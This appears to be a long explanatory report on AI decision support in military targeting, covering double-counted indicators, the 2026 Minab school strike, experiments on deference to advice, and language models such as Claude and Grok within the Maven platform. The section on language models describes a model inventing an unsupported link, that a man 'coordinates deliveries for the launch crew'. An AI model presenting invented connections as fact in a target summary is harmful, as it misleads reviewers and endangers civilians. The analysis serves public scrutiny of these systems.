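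Now suppose the file lists "near launch site", "contact of a suspect" and "unusual movement at night", and all three come from a single evening when his phone was close to a suspect's phone. The reviewer sees the same three lines in both cases, but if the second and third indicators add nothing to the first, the odds rise only once, to 10:99, and the correct probability is 9 per cent.

Real indicators often partly overlap. In the middle row of the table, the second indicator only doubles the odds once the first is known, and the third multiplies them by 1.5.

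| Relation between the indicators | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000:99 | 91% |
| Partly overlapping | 30:99 | 23% |
| The same fact three times | 10:99 | 9% |

The other losses can matter as much. Suppose the three indicators are independent, but the file leaves out the bakery, and keeping a bakery's hours is ten times as common among other men as among crew members. The correct odds are then 100:99, or about 50 per cent instead of 91. If the bakery is irrelevant but there is a 30 per cent chance that the phone belongs to someone else, the probability that this man is a crew member is about 64 per cent.

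A classifier trained on all three indicators together can learn that they overlap, if the overlap appears in its training data. Double counting is more likely when separate programs or agencies each produce a finding and someone later adds the findings up. Intelligence analysts have long called a version of this circular reporting, in which one original report returns through several channels and seems to confirm itself. A reviewer can make the same mistake by reading three overlapping indicators as three independent pieces of evidence.

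### Kinds of opacity

The mathematics inside the model, which people often mean when they call AI a "black box", is only one source of opacity. Human Rights Watch distinguishes several kinds, and they have different remedies.

Technical opacity means that nobody can follow how the model got from its input to its output. A simpler model may solve this. Data opacity means that the reviewer doesn't know what went into the system, such as how old the address is or that one phone supplied three indicators. This problem would remain even if the model were simple enough to work through by hand. Opacity can also arise from how sensors, classifiers and interfaces interact, so that people who each understand one component can't explain the result.

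Institutional opacity comes from secrecy. An agency may classify the source of an intercept, or a company may refuse to disclose how its product works. Procedural opacity comes from missing documentation, too little training or too little time, as when a reviewer has access to every record but only a minute to read them.

American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 suggest that a procedural check can be as basic as whether AI helped to identify a target. US forces attacked more than 85 targets, and Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer publicly said machine-learning algorithms had helped to identify them. According to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*, the command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. If the command kept no record of which targets the software had found, nobody could later compare the error rate for those targets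 with the rate for others.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The fullest reconstruction is the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Staff had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were phoning parents to collect their children. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45.

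The counts of the dead differ. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156, including 120 children. A teachers' union representative told TIME (2026) that some 175 people died, at least 108 of them children. The Associated Press reports Iranian state media's figure as 168 dead in total, but CNN reports it as 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars's count is probably the safest because it is based on names, though a list of names can miss people.

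Satellite images show that the school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes how, between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. It also had a website or other online presence for years.

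The physical evidence points to the United States. Video from that day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the adjacent base, experts found that fragments matched the same missile, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. The number of missiles that hit the school is less certain. Just Security describes three, the second of which struck a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

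Most of what is known about events inside the US military comes from former staff and anonymous officials. They told reporters that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as part of the base, and that Central Command officers used those data to create the coordinates. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) identifies the source of the data as the Modernized Integrated Database.

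The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the school and flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know it was a school.

There were also more general warnings about outdated records. In a documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey summarise, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said the agency's rules required a fresh check of developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts routinely told their superiors that records had gone years without one, and the leadership accepted this. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list of sites not to strike was out of date. Defense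 Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts then stopped the centre's work on updating it.

The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN). Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the platform where staff develop targets.

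This is compatible with the official's statement that target developers did not know about the school. The alerts reportedly showed that information was old, but the note explaining what had changed was in another tool. A commander could therefore have ignored a warning about this target without knowing that children were inside.

The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence was there by 2016, so the images should already have shown a separate site with its own entrances. Either nobody looked closely at them, or someone looked and still saw a naval building because the database labelled it as one.

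The Pentagon has not published its findings. Members of Congress said that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report to the command in April. Cohen's sources said that leaders had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July, though a US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace it. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the attack. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, it took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

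### Whether AI played a part

Maven was in use that day. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that Maven worked with the language model Claude to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. No public evidence shows that either system nominated the school.

Several current and former officials think AI did not cause the strike, and those who spoke to the New York Times called it "human error" regardless of how the target was selected. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, while military software was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets. But O'Connor reports that several media accounts cite US officials who pointed to over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

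Some of this disagreement may be about what "AI's role" means. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that even if software had nothing to do with labelling the building as military, it may have helped move the old label into a strike plan faster than anyone could check it. They add that integrated interfaces make it hard to see where data came from, and that a slower process leaves room for doubt. Their account is plausible, but they infer it from how such systems work and from the speed of the campaign, and don't trace the school's record through Maven.

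Albergotti argues the opposite, that AI would probably have caught the mistake. A program can compare satellite images pixel by pixel, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. This seems right about detection, but an analyst had already detected the change in 2019, and the finding never reached the target database. Better detection would not have helped if its results had gone to the same tool, which was not connected to that database.

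The United States made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. The public evidence on Minab supports little more than this.

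### When the confirmation comes from the same platform

In American practice, human reviewers would normally have rechecked the Minab target 24 to 48 hours before the strike and sent anything odd for computer analysis of the images, according to Albergotti's sources. It is unclear whether anyone requested that analysis. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated label would not have revealed the mistake.

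The reviewer, the lawyer and the commander can all agree on a target in good faith because they read the same database entry. Their agreement then adds almost nothing to the probability that the target is real, just as the second and third indicators from the same phone added nothing.

A reviewer can check whether the confirming evidence would look any different if the nomination were wrong. For example, if the database lists a naval building at a site that now has a playground, a second screen on the same platform and a language model's summary of the database would both still show a naval building, but a new photograph would show the playground.

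A building is often easy to check independently, for example with recent imagery, an internet search, or an analyst who examines the site without being told what it is supposed to be. The man with the phone is harder to check. If the phone belongs to his cousin, more data from it would repeat the original mistake. Someone would have to watch him, or ask a source who knows him and didn't supply the first report. If neither is possible, the reviewer may have no independent check and could approve the nomination only by trusting the system that made it.

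### Explanations, confidence labels and provenance

Designers can give the reviewer an explanation display, which lists the features that contributed most to a score, as in the mock-up for an officer guarding a camp. This helps the reviewer notice if the software has relied on something irrelevant. But an accurate explanation of how a system used its data can't show whether the data were correct. For the school, an accurate explanation might have been "building inside a naval base", which would have seemed a good reason to approve the target.

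Confidence labels have a similar weakness, because a percentage includes any double counting that went into it. The label on the man with the phone could be 91 per cent when the correct probability is 9 per cent. A single label can also hide how much accuracy varies with conditions. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Anyone who relied on the overall figure in those conditions would have overestimated its accuracy by a factor of two or more. These figures are too old to describe the current software.

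Confidence should also fall as a record ages. Suppose that 1 per cent of the military buildings in a database change to civilian use each year. After three years about 3 per cent of the entries would be wrong, and after ten years nearly 10 per cent would be, or almost 100 buildings in a list of 1,000. The real rate is unknown and surely varies between countries, but leaving a label unchanged for a decade amounts to assuming that the rate is zero.

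A provenance display shows where each piece of information came from, when someone collected it and who last checked it. It is the most promising of these remedies because it restores some of the information that fusion removes. If the same phone number appeared beside all three indicators, the reviewer could quickly spot the double counting. The display should also show contrary reports and records that the software considered but did not link, because a list of only supporting sources could make a weak file look thorough.

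Minab is a discouraging example because the platform reportedly warned users about old data and commanders went ahead anyway. If the former analyst is right about the state of the records, many targets in Iran must have been overdue for a check. Warnings on most of the targets in a list don't help a reviewer find the school among them, and they are easy to dismiss all at once when a superior wants targets by morning.

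A stricter design would keep an overdue target off the strike list until someone attached a recent image and recorded what it showed. That would have slowed target preparation at the start of the war, a delay the commanders reportedly wanted to avoid. But the building had been visible to commercial satellites for about ten years before the attack, so most of the checking could have happened in peacetime.

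## How ranking and framing of recommendations affect human choice

Someone has to choose how the screen presents a nomination, and that choice can change the reviewer's decision even when every record is recent, accurate and linked to the right person. The same man could appear third on a list or thirtieth, under the heading "militant" or "phone near launch site". The system might require the reviewer to act to approve him, or only to act to reject him.

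Ranking and framing effects don't depend on a machine, though they are easy to confuse with automation bias. The first name on a list may get more attention even if a clerk typed the list. Researchers can separate the two by giving some people the same advice from a human, as several experiments have done.

### Random advice about a missile strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice about a strike. Participants playing drone operators saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally and rate their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether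 to fire a missile. They received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Strike decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

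In the second experiment, when the robot disagreed with participants, their final answers were correct less than half the time. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random and therefore uninformative.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 68 per cent of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed, and 65 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. The text box is closer to what a targeting officer would see.

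"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for the participants' behavior. They had no way to discover that the robot was guessing, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves. Someone who believes the robot is better has a reason to switch answers, especially when unsure, and the people who switched had been less confident in their first answers. But the participants had no evidence that the robot was better, and they had been told in the introduction that it could be wrong.

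No participant got the same advice from a human, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the adviser being a machine. Holbrook and colleagues also say they did not design the task to imitate real target identification. But participants couldn't go back to the evidence and never learned the outcome, and that probably does carry over to real targeting. A reviewer who approves a man as a target on the basis of phone records is in the same position unless somebody later reports who he was.

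### Whose answer comes first

Anchoring is the tendency of an initial number or verdict to pull later judgements towards it. A reviewer who sees a score of 94 before opening a file may look for reasons why it is right. Writing down a judgement first, such as "probably a baker", gives the reviewer something to compare with the score, but it can be weak protection. Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer first, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed.

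Advice influenced military cadets much less. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to tell friend from enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then revise their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

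In the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time. A group of 702 members of the public of similar age and education did so 18 per cent of the time. Both figures are adjusted for differences in background and skill. Military training could explain the gap, but so could experience with AI, which was more common when the cadets took the test in 2025 than when the public took it in 2022.

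The paper's own headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they appear to be shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. The same problem affects a more surprising result, that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds. Each cadet played five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds had AI advice, which makes roughly 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. If the advice was correct in only half of those 516, cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, and in most of these their first answer was probably already right. The 44 per cent rejection figure is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust AI.

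The cadets and Holbrook's participants may have differed more because of what they could check than because of the cadets' military background. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. A reviewer who sees a playground in a new photograph can similarly check the evidence and overrule the software. Whether the man with the phone belongs to a launch crew is more like the missing symbol, because it is harder for the reviewer to check.

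Everyone in both studies answered before seeing the machine's answer, so neither study measured how much worse people do when they see the machine's answer first. An army would need that comparison before relying on a rule that reviewers must commit to their own answer first.

A first answer may also be less independent than it looks. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. Their errors did not decline with practice, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent months approving Lavender's nominations might base his own first answer on what he learned to look for from the software.

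### "High confidence", "weapon" and "AI"

Kahn and colleagues also varied how they described the adviser. Cadets who read that it had undergone extensive testing changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 4.6 per cent for those who read that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 per cent for an AI and 6.1 per cent for a human). This is good evidence that the description of an adviser can affect a decision separately from any deference to machines.

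Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets responded reasonably to a claim they couldn't check. A reviewer who reads "high confidence" on a nomination is in the same position, so the label's reliability depends on the testing behind it.

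In a 2024 Australian experiment, labels on objects did not significantly change how often trainee officers made the right decision, whether the labels were correct or incorrect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe how they put 81 trainees in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers with a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software.

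That null result is weaker than it sounds. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports that in the blurred version of one scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. Even this gap was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one that would matter over thousands of decisions.

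The conditions also encouraged trainees to trust what they saw over the software's labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Some found the clips too slow to feel urgent, and no superior was demanding more targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use a model under stress and within a hierarchy.

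Ignoring a label can also cause harm. One stranger held either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. In clear footage, trainees had an estimated 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when he held the rifle but only 32 per cent when he held the camera, so most would have shot an unarmed man. Correct labels made no significant difference here either. Kahn and colleagues cite the real case of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

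A reviewer can check a label such as "rifle" or "camera" by looking, but not a label such as "militant". Such a label also states the conclusion that the reviewer is supposed to reach independently. Holbrook's robot gave labels of this kind, "enemy" or "ally", and people mostly accepted them.

People can be more cautious about information when they know it comes from AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments on a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract of *Black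 Box Warfare*, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, lists 2,015 participants, all Israeli military personnel, and calls the pattern algorithmic aversion.

This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to targeting software, though Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that it compares two sources of recommendations. People who approve strikes recommended by software less often than strikes recommended by officers could still be approving too many of both, and they may not be rejecting the right ones. For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the extra detail improved their decisions or merely made the software's recommendations seem as respectable as the officers'.

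If the finding is right, reports that don't say whether software produced a target omit the one label that seems to have made soldiers more careful. Senior Israeli commanders reportedly received such reports.

The study doesn't refute the testimony about hasty approvals in Gaza, where officers reportedly had permission to adopt Lavender's lists. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than operator bias. Even a sceptical reviewer might follow such an instruction.

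### First on the list

The best evidence on ranked lists comes from fingerprint work. When an examiner searches a database for an unknown print, the software lists candidates, most similar first. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed this order. They gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists, each with 15 prints, as part of the examiners' normal casework.

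Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list. They were also more likely to wrongly declare it a match, even when the correct print was further down. The position of the correct print affected how often they wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive.

In ordinary casework, the correct print is usually the first candidate, so the examiners learn to expect it there. This result is harder to dismiss than one from students or online volunteers because the examiners were trained and doing their real jobs.

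The closest parallel in targeting is the step where software identifies a phone's owner. Suppose it lists five possible owners, with one man first and his cousin third. An analyst may examine the first man's records closely, find enough that fits, and only glance at the cousin's. An army could shuffle the five names and lose little, because an analyst can compare all of them.

A long queue of nominations is a different problem because it has no single correct entry, and its ranking can determine who gets reviewed at all. If there are 300 names and time to check only 60, reviewers will check the 60 that the software ranked highest. Shuffling the queue would use scarce review time on weaker cases, so the order has to follow some criterion, and somebody should know what it is. Sorting by score would put different people in front of a reviewer than sorting by how soon each person will be at home.

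### Options that never appear

A list like Maven's, which compares weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, helps an officer choose between two aircraft. If the list doesn't include watching the target for another day, the officer has to think of that option without help. If it has no column for expected civilian harm, the fastest option may look like the best one.

People can also read the absence of an alert as information. If software normally marks civilians, an unmarked building looks empty. Human Rights Watch's example of an area full of dead phones illustrates this mistake. When someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt, psychologists call it an omission error. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test for omission errors because their cadets could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

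There is little evidence on how omitting options affects human choice. An article published by the CIA (2026) argues that generative AI selects the arguments that reach an analyst and may steer analysts towards mainstream interpretations and away from dissent. The article reports no experiment, but the difficulty is real, since a reviewer can reject a bad option on the screen much more easily than notice that a good one is missing.

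Software can also help people find what they would have missed. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 participants the same 50 media articles and a series of realistic intelligence tasks under time pressure. A randomly chosen group could use an AI tool that searched and summarised the text and picked out names. The group with the tool produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in the sources than the other participants.

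Thirty people is a small sample. Much of the evidence about the man with the phone is also ambiguous or contradictory, and Nitzl and colleagues warn about using AI on such material. The tool did help the participants, but they could open every original article, a safeguard that a reviewer who receives only a finished nomination lacks.

### Approval as the default

A default is what happens if nobody acts. A nomination might expire at the end of the shift unless someone approves it, or it might move on to the strike cell unless someone objects. People often leave a default in place because changing it takes effort and they need a reason to do it.

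None of the targeting experiments compared these two designs, but the West Point experiment suggests how their effects might differ. Its screen reminded cadets of their own first answer and asked them to confirm or revise it, so that answer was the default. Cadets' reluctance to switch protected them from wrong advice. In a system that presents nominations for approval, the default is usually the software's answer, so the same reluctance could lead operators to approve a wrong nomination.

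A default of not striking helps against inattention but does little against a reviewer who is confidently mistaken. Holbrook's participants readily abandoned their own answers when they felt unsure. In the Australian clips, trainees had to act to fire, and most trainees still shot the man with the camera.

The reported approval of junior targets in Gaza worked much like a default, regardless of how the interface looked. Being on the list was enough for approval unless the officer heard a woman's voice. To reject a man for any other reason, the officer would have had to find that reason.

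### Targets missed or civilians spared

In the earlier example of a million people, the looser threshold halves the number of missed targets and triples the number of wrong listings. A commander told only about the missed targets may well decide differently from one told only about the wrong listings.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested how advice affected the choices of 62 US military cadets. Each cadet worked on command exercises with a robot or human assistant for three months. The cadets then faced a fictional war with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians would kill about six million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers would kill about four million. The cadets chose once before receiving advice, again after advice to minimise total deaths, and a third time after advice to minimise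 civilian deaths, and neither piece of advice added any facts.

After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and 28 of those 30 changed again after the second. Those first changes were about as common with a human assistant (10 of 21 cadets) as with a robot (20 of 41). As with the "tested" label at West Point, the content of the message had an effect that didn't depend on its coming from a machine.

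The experiment had no group that made three choices without any advice, so some cadets may have changed their choices because they were asked again. Every cadet heard about total deaths first and civilian deaths second, so the results can't separate the effect of each message from the effect of hearing it last. The cadets were about 19 years old and were choosing between hypothetical options involving millions of deaths. An experienced officer with a lawyer in the room and a fixed limit on civilian harm would have less freedom to change their choice.

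Even so, an officer has to weigh the same two things, and the cadets' choices were unstable even though every option listed its approximate casualties. Of the 30 who changed their choice after the first advice, 16 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one. Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems present competing considerations together rather than one after another. For a threshold or a strike list, that would mean showing the expected numbers of missed targets and civilians harmed side by side, before anyone recommends anything.

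## Language models in targeting software

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate more of it. A model added to a targeting platform can give the reviewer several paragraphs on who a person is, why they matter and what to do about them, whereas older software gave a label, a score or a place on a list. The US military had such a model in Maven during its 2026 campaign against Iran.

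### What the model adds to the platform

Maven's image-recognition models find objects in pictures, and its ranking algorithm compares the weapons that could hit them. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to language models, which, unlike those two components, can answer questions typed in ordinary English. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes a tool for analysing uploaded files, another that gives users assistants with access to their organisation's information, and a third for building new functions without writing code.

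Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US imagery analysis agency, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action (alternative plans for a commander). They can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. In an illustrative scenario from a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. By March 2026 the company was describing an assistant that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

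A target nomination is largely a summary of a file followed by a recommendation, so a model with these functions could draft one. It could also turn the weapon ranking into a sentence about which bomb to use.

### One question about the town

Suppose an officer investigating the rocket fire enters the query "Which men in the northern district were near last week's launches, and what do we know about them?"

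When an officer asks for phones near a place, the model has to turn the request into database searches, which means choosing a distance for "near". A search within 200 metres might return a dozen phones, and one within a kilometre several hundred. The officer may never learn which distance the software used.

The search returns more records than the model can usefully process, so the software gives the model only those that best match the question. A report that the man with the phone opens a bakery at five every morning doesn't match a question about rocket launches, so the software leaves it out. It also leaves out a report that spells his name differently. A reader can't detect these retrieval failures from the answer.

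Next, the model summarizes the material it has. The interpreter's note on the intercepted call read "a delivery, possibly flour", and the summary reads "discussed a delivery". The summary is accurate, but it omits the interpreter's uncertainty about what was being delivered.

The model may also write that the man "coordinates deliveries for the launch crew", which no record states. Woodcock and Dorsey note that language models are well known for confidently presenting inaccurate information as fact, an error usually called hallucination. A reviewer who looks for the record of an invented phone call won't find one, but an invented connection is harder to catch because the phone, the van and the call are all real and only the claim that the man coordinates deliveries is made up.

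The officer then asks for options, and the model drafts a target nomination and suggests a munition. Even if a separate program supplies the blast radius figures, the model can miscopy them or leave one out. Finally, somebody saves the summary, and a search the next month retrieves it as if it were a new report on the man, which is another case of circular reporting.

Small error rates add up over the length of a text. If each sentence in a target nomination summary has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a ten-sentence summary has an 82 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. About 180 of every 1,000 such summaries would contain at least one.

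### Claude in the Iran campaign

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model Claude provided Maven's language functions when the war began. The U.S. Department of War has listed Maven among the platforms with built-in generative models.

The Washington Post gives the most specific account of what Claude did. In passages quoted on skybrian-links, a personal link page, two people familiar with the system said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* calls this the first large-scale use of generative AI in American combat operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior US officials also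 said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, but that description covers the whole platform rather than Claude alone.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes that Claude recommended targets. It describes Claude as an add-on, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says that Claude is a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronise Maven's other parts and doesn't directly provide targeting recommendations.

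Both accounts could be accurate. Other models and databases may have found the candidate targets, while Claude assembled them into an answer when a planner asked for the most important ones. The planner would still have received a ranked list from Claude. An interface can also affect the results, as it did in the query about the town, when it interpreted "near" and omitted the bakery. No public record shows what planners asked Claude or how often they rejected its answers.

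The Pentagon has since removed Anthropic's model from Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), reprinted from the BBC's Spanish service, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

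In his quoted remarks, Michael does not say which model makes fewer mistakes. Scientific American notes that each model has its own typical failures. Officers who had learned over months where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong would have had to learn the typical errors of its replacements from scratch.

### The 2,000 targets attributed to Grok

In July 2026 Woodcock and Dorsey cited reports that forces had attacked about 5,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, 2,000 of them "generated by Grok". The figure of 2,000 originally came from a lawsuit about air pollution.

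Grok was in use within Maven, according to a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described in *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), an AFP report carried by L'Orient Today. Stanley praised the efficiency Grok had made possible and said that Maven had allowed US forces to attack 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. The Justice Department submitted his statement in a lawsuit that the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, brought against Grok's developer, xAI, over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. The department intervened on xAI's side on 15 June, arguing that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations.

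Later accounts credited Grok instead of Maven. According to an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*, the department said that the military version of Grok had enabled the 2,000 strikes. The headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* makes a slightly stronger claim, although the article notes that the filing did not describe Grok as independently making battlefield decisions. None of the quoted testimony uses the still stronger word "generated", and the fact that Maven helped with a strike doesn't show who or what nominated the target.

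The dates make the claim even less likely. The war began on 28 February. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Stanley's own estimate that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. Michael has said that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". xAI's December 2025 announcement, *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI*, mainly concerned GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing xAI's models, along with others, as replacements on classified systems.

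If Stanley meant the first four days of the war, the language model in Maven was almost certainly Claude. The figure of 5,000 targets in that time is also hard to reconcile with Admiral Cooper's count of 5,500 by the twelfth day, unless the 5,000 includes Israeli strikes. The filing is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by mid-June, but not that it nominated any targets. It also came from lawyers whose argument depended on Grok's importance to the military.

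### What the suppliers' terms rule out

Anthropic lost its place in Maven in a dispute about other uses of Claude. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to drop those limits when the Pentagon renegotiated its contract. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI in those ways, but that companies had to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

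The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering its options, including review by the full court.

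The ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover systems that only recommend targets. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*), Amodei (2026) lists intelligence analysis among the military uses that his company, Anthropic, already served. The statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. A system that recommends a person as a target and waits for an officer's approval falls outside that definition, however little the officer checks the recommendation.

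Amodei justifies the ban on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. This concern also applies to models that nominate targets for human review, which the ban does not cover. If he is right, the safety of a nomination depends on the reviewer's ability to notice the model's mistakes. Anthropic could reply that a human check makes an imperfect tool usable, which is fair where reviewers actually scrutinize the nominations.

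OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* permits "all lawful purposes", subject to established oversight protocols. It also keeps the models in the cloud, under safeguards that OpenAI runs, and off "edge devices", hardware in the field such as drones. The cloud-only restriction could help keep ChatGPT out of a drone's guidance system, but it does little to limit its use in Maven, where ChatGPT now runs and staff query models over a network.

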